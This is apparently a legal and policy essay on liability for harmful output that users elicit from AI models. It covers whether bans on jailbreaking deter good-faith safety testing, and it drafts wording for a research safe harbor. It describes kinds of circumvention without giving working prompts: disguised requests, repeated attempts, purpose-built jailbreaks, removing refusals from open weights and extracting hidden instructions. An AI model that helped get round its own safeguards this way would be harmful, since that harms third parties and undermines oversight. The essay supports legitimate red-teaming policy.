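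The main objection to strict liability is that open-weight developers often give away most of the value they create. Suppose a release is worth $20 million a year to the public, earns the developer $1 million and causes $10 million of harm that no safeguard can prevent. The release does more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose about $9 million a year, so it would not release the weights. If the harm were $30 million, the release would do more harm than good, but a developer that never paid for harm would still go ahead. A carelessness rule can handle both cases only if courts are willing to judge the decision to release the model, and few judges will want to estimate a model's public value.

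People in the industry disagree about that value, and both sides have commercial interests in the answer. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, thinks open-weight models are more likely to do the opposite.

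The AI LEAD Act protects developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Every developer that releases weights can now anticipate that someone will remove the model's refusals. Read literally, the bill gives open-weight developers little protection from liability for the most common kind of tampering, and its text doesn't show whether the drafters intended this.

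Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the person who does it will almost never take on those duties.

### The positions applied to each grade

A legislature can combine parts of these positions. For hosted models, the hypothetical example supports making a careless developer liable to third parties, including for whatever the user cannot pay. The amount the developer may recover from the user can then depend on how much effort the user put into eliciting the output and how much control each party had. People harmed despite reasonable safeguards would still go uncompensated unless the legislature chose strict liability or set up a fund for them.

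The table applies to cases where the output hurts a third party and the user meant to get it. Even under strict liability, the developer can try to get the user to reimburse it. Grade 5 has two rows because misusing an account and altering a model leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

| Grade | User alone | Developer strictly | Developer only if careless | Shares by effort and control |
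|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain request | User pays, even if unaware of the rule | Developer pays | Probably liable, because the safeguard failed at its easiest task | Mostly the developer |
| 2. Disguised purpose | User pays | Developer pays | Liable if a flimsy pretext worked | Divided, with more on the user for a better lie |
| 3. Repeated attempts | User pays | Developer pays | Liable if it recorded many refusals and unreasonably did nothing | More on the user, less so if the developer ignored warnings |
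| 4. Purpose-built jailbreak | User pays | Developer pays | Liable if the technique was public and it had time to block it | Mostly the user if the technique was new |
| 5a. Misused account | User pays | Developer pays | Liable if its account security was poor | Almost all on the user |
| 5b. Altered open-weight model | User pays, if anyone can find them | Developer pays, unless the law exempts altered copies | Liable only if releasing the weights was careless | User for the alteration and the harmful use, developer only for the release |

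## Whether bans on elicitation deter legitimate safety testing

If the law divides a loss according to how hard a safeguard was to defeat, a court needs to know whether the weakness was already public and how long the developer had to fix it. Much of that information comes from outside testing, which most developers' terms forbid. Critics argue that bans on circumvention drive away honest testers along with abusers.

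Bans on elicitation deter legitimate safety testing only if testers find or report fewer weaknesses than they would if the terms exempted good-faith research. The researcher in the invented pair might never start her project, or she might finish it but show the results only to friends, so the company fixes nothing. Or she might test only what the company approves, which may leave out the weaknesses that would embarrass it most. The ban has not deterred her if she complains about it but still tests and reports as she did before.

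### What would count as evidence

Account suspensions and legal threats are the easiest evidence to document. They show that a company enforces its rules, but little about how other testers react. Abandoned projects are more direct evidence of deterrence, but projects that nobody dared to start rarely leave a record. A survey can uncover such projects if it includes people who left the field as well as those who stayed. The best evidence would come from comparing the amount of testing before and after a company began to protect testers, or from comparing AI with a field where testers already have protection.

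The obvious comparison is computer security, where many software companies now promise not to sue people who follow their rules when reporting flaws. In 2016, when such promises were less common, a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a survey of security researchers. Of those who responded, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw, but 92% said they generally did coordinate disclosure in some form. The survey did not measure how many flaws went unreported for fear of legal action.

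### Seven developers in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere treated outside testers at the time. The table shows the main criteria and which companies met them.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a usage policy | All seven | None |
| Gives access to more than the final output, such as the model's probabilities for the next word | OpenAI, Meta | None |
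| Has an access program for researchers | OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic |
| Has a legal safe harbor that covers more than security flaws | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Describes how it enforces its policy | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
| Explains why it blocked a request | None | Google, Inflection |
| Lets users appeal | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney | None |

The three partial safe harbors were written mainly for traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety in late January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous, and OpenAI did not reply when they emailed to ask how its usage policy treated research.

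Cohere had no formal safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks. Testers had to report any forbidden output immediately and use it only to document the result. For an outsider who wanted to study harmful output, this permission was probably more useful than a safe harbor that covered only security research.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended the most researchers, although it was one of the three companies with an appeals process. They withhold most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or whether a tester had done something else to warrant one. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly.

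The paper's evidence of deterrence comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who waited to see what happened to the first people to try something, tested text because images seemed riskier, or shared findings only with close contacts. These are the effects that critics of the bans predict. However, as the authors point out, everyone in these discussions had chosen to do safety research, so the discussions left out anyone the terms had driven away. That probably makes deterrence look rarer than it was. But many of the people describing it were campaigning for a safe harbor, which may have made it look more common.

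### Reid Southen and Midjourney

The best-documented suspensions are those of Reid Southen, a film concept artist. In late 2023 he began publishing images from Midjourney's image generator that closely resembled frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the work in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. Some of the prompts did not name a film, such as "animated toys", which produced characters from *Toy Story*.

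Midjourney banned Southen twice after he began reporting his results. It also changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

The timing suggests retaliation, although Midjourney could say it acted because he was deliberately producing infringing images. Many of his prompts were plain requests, so an exemption from a ban on circumvention would not have protected him unless he was also exempt from the rule on content.

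Southen completed his project, so his case is better evidence that bans can make testing expensive than that they stop it. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, write that such suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and that companies can block a tester's credit card and email address. A professional who wants to prove a point may accept this, but a student who needs the same account for a thesis may decide not to start.

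### Approvals and suspensions by 2026

The 2024 comparison is now out of date. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff within weeks of its publication, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 are too old for a test of current safeguards. Testers still depend on permission from OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI's 2024 promise to academic researchers still stands, an academic who tests without an invitation may be safe from a lawsuit but still be breaking the usage policy.

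Companies do invite outsiders to test their models. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, from January 2026, describes a network of testers whom OpenAI vets and assigns to projects at its discretion, some of whom work as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI also lets researchers apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. These programs produce findings, but OpenAI decides who takes part. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get access, and that some applicants never heard back.

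OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models through one account, also requires customers to get approval before red-teaming any of them, because most developers' terms do not support red-teaming. According to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*, an unapproved tester risks a ban from one developer's models or from the whole platform. A tester who compares ten models through OpenRouter could therefore lose access to all ten after a complaint about testing one.

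In the clearest recent suspension, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j on 23 October 2026 for "cyber abuse". According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), he had used OpenAI's models as a tool to analyze the software in his own Samsung television, and had published the work two days before the ban. He lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days later OpenAI apologized, wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored his access.

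Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that other people who took apart software on their own devices met similar warnings and restrictions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the company did not prohibit reverse engineering and that the blocks were "mostly accidental". He is probably right, since it is hard to tell from a request whether the person owns the device. But an accidental ban can still deter people. Matt Brown, a security consultant who tests devices, told Koebler that he was investing in his own hardware and open-weight models because he did not want to depend on a service that would eventually lock him out.

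Brown's decision is good evidence that restrictions change what professionals do. However, he was not testing a model's safeguards, and he continued his research with a different model. Someone who wants to test ChatGPT's safeguards cannot switch so easily, because testing an open-weight model reveals nothing about the filters on OpenAI's service.

In December 2025, Reddit closed a forum of more than 229,000 members where people shared ways around ChatGPT's safeguards, just as X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking punishable, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Some members may have been honest testers, but a public forum of that size also supplies abusers with working jailbreaks, so its closure is weak evidence about whether research has suffered.

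### What computer-misuse law adds

A tester who breaks the terms may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Microsoft used against the sellers of stolen access. The act also punishes people who are allowed to use a computer but exceed their authorized access, and it allows civil suits, generally for losses of at least $5,000. If breaking any rule in a website's terms made access unauthorized, every jailbreak could be a federal crime.

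The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license-plate database in return for money. He had valid credentials but was not allowed to use them for that purpose. The Court held 6–3 that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they merely have a bad reason for obtaining information they are entitled to see.

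Applied to a chatbot, the decision favors the tester. A user with a valid account is entitled to send messages and read the replies. If she gets the model to write a false accusation, she has not entered a closed part of the company's computers, even though the company did not want the model to write that text. Her position is weaker if she extracts the company's hidden instructions or another customer's data, since those look more like locked files. The Court also left open whether a contract can close off access or only a technical barrier can.

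The year before *Van Buren*, a federal judge reached a similar result in *Sandvig v. Barr* for researchers who planned to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. The judge concluded that breaking a consumer site's terms would not by itself violate the act. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, also writing in 2020, warned that courts then read the act so differently that the same attack on a machine-learning system could be lawful in one part of the country and illegal in another. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading. In 2024 Kumar presented a workshop paper titled *Ignore safety directions. Violate the CFAA?* *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could audit AI companies, cites both works.

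Returning after a ban is legally riskier than the jailbreak. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The court added that breaching the terms of use alone would not have been enough. The decision predates *Van Buren*, and an automated suspension notice may be less clear than a lawyer's letter. Still, a tester who opens another account after a ban, as Southen did, gives the company a better legal argument than the jailbreak alone would.

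The US Justice Department reduced researchers' criminal risk in May 2022 with a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The research must consist solely of testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results mainly to promote security or safety. It is unclear whether a chatbot that invents a theft has a "security flaw". Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at HackerOne, which runs reward programs for reporting flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

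Another part of the policy may help AI testers more. In announcing the policy, the department explained that violating an access restriction in a website's terms is not enough on its own to justify federal charges. That protects a tester whether or not her research concerns security. But the policy only guides federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, nor does it cover other crimes. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content, particularly images, can be illegal even for a red-teamer.

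### The Copyright Office's refusal

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Industry groups and academics, including several who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful output too. The Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

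The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024, mainly because it thought that the researchers did not need one. *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that a guardrail does not control access to a copyrighted work in the way that a password does, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get past it and produce a response. The company's system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other message, so the user may defeat the safeguard's purpose but does not disable or bypass the technology itself. The Office reasoned similarly about rate limits, which restrict how fast a user can send requests, and about opening a new account after a ban.

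The Copyright Office also worried that granting the exemption might do harm by implying that testers without one were breaking the law. Suzy Wilson, a lawyer at the Office, said that it was not judging the value of the research when it refused the exemption, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome a partial win, because if a company threatens a tester under section 1201, the tester can now quote the Office's reasoning. But courts do not have to follow that reasoning, and the Office stressed that its record was thin. The NTIA, which advises the Office on exemptions, disagreed on one point: it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention. Extracting them is thus among the riskier things a tester can do under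 both section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Office thought that using new accounts falls outside section 1201, but that view is no defense to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the Office added that it was not approving the practice.

The Office also looked for evidence of deterrence and found little. It noted that Southen had finished his project, that Midjourney had never threatened him under section 1201, and that many researchers had published jailbreak studies of hosted models without apparent reprisal. The exemption's supporters could not name a project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201.

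The Office asked whether one section of copyright law kept researchers away, and it concluded that the companies' control of their own platforms did so instead. Its conclusion therefore does not show that terms of use have no deterrent effect. *Masterkey*, one of the studies it cited as an example, tested jailbreaks on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The researchers left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of their main experiment and ran a smaller test on it, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. This did not help the case for a copyright exemption, but it is one of the few documented examples of suspensions reducing the scope of a safety study.

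In the current round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped the new requests into ten classes, described in its notice of 28 October. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Anyone who wants to use this round to protect AI testing should check whether one of the classes covers it and bring a specific example of research that section 1201 prevented.

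### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Social media companies have used their terms against researchers for longer than AI companies have. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. That October, Facebook wrote to the researchers telling them to stop, because its terms forbade automated data collection. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts.

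Facebook argued that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect its users' privacy. Two days after Facebook disabled the accounts, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not sue the researchers, but the dispute over one project also ended their access to Facebook data that they were using in several others to study misinformation.

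The case shows that a company may not leave researchers alone just because they are well known. Facebook knew who these researchers were and what they were doing, and it acted against them partly for that reason. But the extension collected material about real advertisers from real users' screens, which gave Facebook a privacy argument that an AI company lacks when a tester asks a chatbot about an invented person.

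In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later counted Grok's sexualized images, partly for breaking its terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, and X appealed. In November 2023, while the suit was pending, Reuters reported on a Coalition for Independent Technology Research survey of people who studied the platform. Respondents had canceled 30 projects, stalled 47 and moved 27 to other platforms, and most feared that X would sue them. X had also started charging high prices for its data, which probably explains many of the lost projects, so the survey cannot show how many projects the fear of a lawsuit alone would have stopped. A similar survey of AI testers would need to ask about cost and legal risk separately.

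### The companies' reply

Developers can fairly say they need a ban they can enforce quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked researchers who might have been using Claude for dangerous biology. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the researchers had concealed their locations and what they were working on, and one had used an automatically generated account. Anthropic did not know whether they meant any harm, but waiting to find out could have been disastrous. But honest testers may also need to disguise their purpose or open extra accounts, so a company that looks only at behavior will sometimes block them too.

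This is a strong argument for letting companies suspend accounts before they are sure, but a weaker one for banning all unapproved testing, because a company can suspend an account first and restore it once the tester has explained. OpenAI did that for log4j, though 11 days is a long time to lose a working tool. Cohere's 2024 policy also shows that a company can forbid harmful use while permitting adversarial testing.

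Companies can also argue that they seldom enforce the bans against known researchers. The record partly supports them, since the safe harbor paper itself called OpenAI's enforcement lax, and no developer is publicly known to have sued a good-faith tester for a jailbreak. But rare penalties can deter people if they are severe enough. Suppose a project is worth $10,000 to a researcher, and losing her account would cost her $400,000 of other work. If the risk of a ban is 2%, the expected cost is $8,000 and she goes ahead, but at 3% it is $12,000 and she doesn't, even though the company would leave 97% of such projects alone.

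The strongest evidence for the companies is the amount of published jailbreak research. Academics have published attacks on every major developer's models, often naming them, and many still have their accounts. This disproves the claim that bans make independent testing impossible. It also suggests that researchers who study text jailbreaks at established universities face little risk in practice.

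The number of published papers does not show how much research bans have prevented. If bans stopped 40% of 500 planned projects, 300 papers would still appear and the field would look busy. Bans would probably also stop some kinds of research more than others. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the testing they knew of involved either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without risking an account. They also described people avoiding images and other provocative output. So there can be many papers on text jailbreaks but very little independent work on sexual images of real people, where the Grok episode showed how badly safeguards can fail.

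Bans and suspensions have made testing harder, narrowed at least one published study and pushed some researchers towards models they can run themselves, but nobody has measured how many weaknesses went unreported as a result. Developers hold some of the missing data, and could publish how many accounts they suspend for circumventing safeguards, how many of those users say they were doing research, and how many they reinstate.

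## Writing a safe harbor for researchers

A developer can keep its ban on circumvention and still allow outside testing by adding an exception for research. The exception has to cover the hypothetical researcher who reported the weakness, but not the hypothetical man who posted the accusation.

### Lawsuits and account bans

Longpre and colleagues proposed a technical safe harbor as well as a legal one because a company that promises not to sue a tester can still close her account. Under their model wording for the legal safe harbor, the company gives up any claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any of its own terms that would forbid the test. If someone else sues the tester, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith. The company does not promise to pay her legal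 costs, so a drafter who wants that commitment has to add it.

The copyright statute is worth naming in a safe harbor, even though the Copyright Office thinks jailbreak prompts fall outside it, because the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably still violates section 1201.

Under the technical part, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It also offers independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process, and restores wrongly suspended accounts. It may not restrict research for going against the company's interests, a rule that would have helped Reid Southen when Midjourney banned him.

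The technical promise matters more to most testers, because companies suspend accounts far more readily than they sue. It also takes companies more work, because someone has to read the appeals. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting both protections in March 2024. Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies had indicated they would change nothing until the government compelled them. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to AI platforms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that few companies actively protected such work.

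### HackerOne's standard wording

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, ready-made legal terms for companies that use its platform to receive reports of flaws. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the terms exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of use and promises not to sue or report researchers, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will confirm the researcher's good faith on request.

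Anyone can qualify, with or without a university post. The statement defines good-faith research by three features of the work:

- The researcher is testing, investigating or correcting a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome".
- She designs the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- She uses what she learns primarily to promote the safety or security of the system or the people who use it.

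The words "unintended outcome" cover a chatbot that invents a theft, but the Justice Department's policy on security flaws may not. HackerOne's older statement for ordinary software also requires the researcher to act "solely" for good-faith purposes. The AI statement omits that word, so a tester who also hopes to publish a paper has less reason to worry about losing protection.

The third feature mentions only the system and its users, which is too narrow for many of the harms in elicitation cases, because the people harmed are often third parties. A sympathetic reader would accept that preventing a model from libeling strangers makes it safer, but a drafter can remove the doubt by adding "or anyone its output may affect".

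A researcher may lose the protection for some conduct. The statement's examples are withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competitor. IBM's safe harbor for security research adds a useful rule that testers must stop and notify the company once they have established that a vulnerability exists or come across sensitive data. With a chatbot, however, one success may be luck, and stopping at the first forbidden answer would prevent anyone from measuring how often the safeguard fails. A better limit is the number of outputs needed for that measurement.

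In its guide for companies, HackerOne rejects the sole discretion that Anthropic and Meta claimed in 2024 to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. It says the company and the researcher should try to agree, and follow the field's best practices if they can't. The company also may not withdraw the protection afterwards. These principles are sensible, but HackerOne provides no one to apply them if the two sides still disagree. A researcher who loses her account has no obvious person to appeal to, although she could ask a judge to apply the company's promise if she were sued.

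The statement doesn't mention account suspensions. A tester can argue that she hasn't breached terms the company exempted her from, but many companies reserve the right to close accounts for other reasons. HackerOne's framework is therefore mainly a legal safe harbor, and a company that adopts it still has to write the technical part, which protects testers from suspension.

HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but each customer has to switch on the AI safe harbor separately. CyberScoop reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programs. Companies that adopt the framework display a badge on their HackerOne page, so a tester can check whether a company has done so. Adopting the safe harbor does not add any systems to a company's program, and a company could display the badge while accepting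 reports only about its website. A tester therefore also needs to check the list of systems the program covers.

### Approval before the test or review after it

HackerOne's framework lets researchers start without asking permission, while verified-access programs require them to apply first. Anthropic has two such programs, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved users access to Claude with adjusted safeguards. Someone who tests hospital networks for weaknesses, for example, may need answers that Claude would otherwise block.

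These programs help people who use Claude as a tool, which is different from testing it. A biologist with adjusted safeguards learns little about the safeguards everyone else gets, and a researcher who studies false accusations works in neither of the fields the programs cover. A drafter should count verified access as a safe harbor only if the program's terms also permit attacks on the safeguards.

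The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. Evaluators lose that protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, use their findings as a threat, or ignore the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

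Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The promise protects only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, and the chapter covers only systemic risks, such as biological weapons and large-scale hacking. It therefore doesn't protect a lone researcher who gets a chatbot to libel someone.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | When the company decides | Promise not to sue | Protection for the account |
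|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Anyone who follows the rules | Before or after the test | Yes | Yes, with independent review or appeal |
| HackerOne's statement | Anyone who follows the rules | After | Yes | None stated, beyond the exemption from the terms |
| Anthropic's verification programs | Approved users in two fields | Before | None in the usage policy | Fewer blocks, for approved work |
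| EU code | Evaluators whom the developer accepts | Before | Yes | Yes, but no appeal |

Advance approval gives the tester certainty and lets the company check who she is, but the company can also turn away people whose findings it would rather not see. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could instead approve researchers, give them traceable access, and take responsibility for any misuse. That would reduce favoritism, but an artist like Southen might not find a university willing to vouch for him.

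Letting people test unannounced also helps keep the results valid. If a company knows which accounts belong to testers, it might apply stricter filters to them, deliberately or not, and the results would no longer show what ordinary users can get. Optional registration may work best, with unregistered testers relying on an appeal.

### What a company cannot waive

A company can waive only its own claims. If the researcher's report named the neighbor and reached other people, he could sue her for defamation whatever the developer had promised. A songwriter could likewise sue a tester for copyright infringement for publishing the songwriter's lyrics as proof of copying.

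Other companies also keep their legal claims, and HackerOne's statement includes a warning that it does not bind them. A tester who reaches a model through someone else's service therefore needs permission from each company whose terms she accepted. If a shop runs its chat window on a developer's model, the developer may have authorized the test while the shop has not. Similarly, OpenRouter can ban a tester it hasn't approved, even if the company whose system she is testing has no objection.

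A company also cannot authorize a crime. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that Britain's new offense on non-consensual intimate images covers intentional requests. A researcher who asks an image generator to undress a real woman may therefore have committed the offense even if the generator refuses. The researcher can avoid this problem by using a photo of a consenting adult.

The promise not to report researchers also needs an exception for reports the law requires. HackerOne's statement has no exception for crimes or legal duties, and GitHub similarly promises not to notify the police about good-faith violations of its rules for security research. American online services must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, so an AI company that copied either promise word for word would be making a promise it could not lawfully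 keep.

### Testing for child abuse imagery

A developer needs to know whether its image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, but testing this directly means committing a serious crime. The British government acknowledged this problem in November 2025. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies were legally blocked from such tests or faced significant legal risk, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed.

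In the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Parliament gave a minister the power to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to specified offenses. The government first planned this for child abuse images, then extended it to advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the minister may also let organizations possess image generators optimized for making abuse images. The same Act makes possessing one a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years.

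The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only some provisions came into force on 29 June. By early December there were no reports of regulations under the testing power. A tester has no defense under the Act until a minister makes those regulations and authorizes that particular tester.

In the United States, the main federal statutes cover computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and they have no exemption for safety testing. People with fewer than three images have a narrow defense to a possession charge if they promptly destroy the images or report them to the police. This might help a tester who got such an image by accident, but not one who set out to make it. A favorable American judgment would not help a tester in Britain either. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would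 Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) explains how far the two countries' laws on these images diverge.

Longpre and colleagues think governments may have to put protection for tests of illegal content into statute. Britain's approach of requiring government approval first suits this subject, because an abuse image is criminal as soon as it exists. A libel does its harm when someone publishes it, so a company can wait and judge the tester by what she did with the text. Meanwhile, a company can switch off its image generator and check whether its text filter catches abusive requests, though this doesn't show what the generator would produce if the filter failed.

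### A research exception, sentence by sentence

Here is a typical circumvention ban, close to Anthropic's:

> Users must not intentionally bypass the service's safeguards, including by jailbreaking, without our prior authorization.

The last four words make the drafter's job easier. The company can leave the ban alone and publish a standing authorization beneath it:

> We authorize anyone to test our models in good faith for behavior that could harm users or other people.

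"Anyone" means that the tester's conduct matters and her job doesn't. "Other people" brings in neighbors, people in photographs and copyright owners.

> This authorization covers requests for output that our content rules forbid, but not output that is illegal to request, create or possess.

Without this sentence, a researcher with permission to jailbreak the model could still break the rule against creating deceptive information about a person. The exclusion at the end keeps the company from appearing to authorize a crime.

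> Researchers must take reasonable care not to harm anyone, collect no more harmful output than the test needs, and share that output only with us or with people helping to verify or fix the problem.

> They must report any weakness to us promptly and follow our disclosure policy before publishing the method.

The limit on sharing covers only the harmful output, so the researcher can still describe her findings. The disclosure policy needs to set a deadline for the company. Otherwise, the company could use the researcher's duty to follow the policy to block publication indefinitely.

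> If researchers honestly try to meet these conditions, we will not sue them or seek compensation from them for our losses, and we will report them to the authorities only if the law requires it.

The wording "honestly try" follows GitHub's policy, which also excuses accidental violations. Giving up the claim for losses stops the indemnity clause from applying, which a promise not to sue over the jailbreak would not do by itself.

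> We may suspend an account that appears to be bypassing safeguards, but we will give the reason, answer an appeal within seven days, and restore the account if its owner met these conditions.

> If we reject the appeal, the researcher may take it to an independent reviewer, whose decision we will accept.

The seven-day period is adjustable, and a company with few users could manage two days. The reviewer might be a university panel or a nonprofit, as long as the company can't dismiss it for making a decision the company dislikes.

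> Changes to this policy do not affect tests that researchers have already carried out.

The researcher in the invented pair meets the conditions because she looked for behavior that could harm other people, did not share the accusation, and reported the weakness. If an automated system suspended her after the twelfth message, she could send her test plan and report with her appeal. The wording about reasonable care matters in her case because she typed her neighbor's real name when an invented one might have worked as well. Under a stricter condition, such as requiring invented people in every test, she would have lost the protection although she harmed nobody.

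The man does not qualify for the safe harbor because he published the accusation, and sending a report after the neighbor complained would not change that. He therefore had no authorization, so the original ban and any indemnity clause he agreed to both apply.

A harder case is a man who gets the model to write the accusation, reports the weakness that afternoon, wins his account back and posts the accusation a week later. The exception protects him for that week, but it doesn't make the neighbor worse off, because the man had the text before anyone suspended him and he loses the protection by posting it. The company also learns of the weakness a week earlier than it otherwise would have.

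### Impostors and risky tests

The most obvious objection is that abusers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, so anyone who misused the output gets none. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for accounts, because an abuser with a working account can do more damage while the company investigates. The model exception therefore lets the company suspend an account before investigating.

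Appeals could still let some abusers back in. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts a month for bypassing safeguards, and 200 of them belong to honest researchers. All 200 researchers appeal, and so do 490 (5%) of the other 9,800 users. Reviewing these 690 appeals at half an hour each takes 345 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs. If the reviewers wrongly accept one in ten of the abusers' appeals, they restore 49 abusers' accounts along with the researchers'.

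If half of the abusers appealed, the same error rate would reinstate 490 of them, more than twice the number of researchers. So the system works only if appealing is unattractive to people who are lying. Requiring a report of the weakness does much to discourage them, because an abuser would have to disclose the method he wants to keep using. The requirement adds little work for an honest tester, who has already written the report.

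Critics also fear that protection will encourage dangerous tests. Klyman and colleagues answer that safety testing adds no risk, because hostile governments will find the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because a tester who obtains working instructions for a biological weapon has created a document that someone could steal. That risk remains even if a foreign laboratory might have obtained such instructions too. Their other argument, that a safe harbor covers only people who follow strict rules, is stronger because those rules can differ by subject.

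For the few subjects in which the output is dangerous in itself, the drafter can add a sentence to the exception:

> Tests that seek instructions for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons need our written approval first.

This gives the company control over the tests that might embarrass it most. Published criteria, like those in the EU code, and a deadline for answering applications would limit that control, and the independent reviewer could hear appeals from people the company turns down. The list should stay short, because if companies add defamation, self-harm and sexual images of adults to it, most testers will again need permission before they start.

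## Testing a model and disclosing a jailbreak

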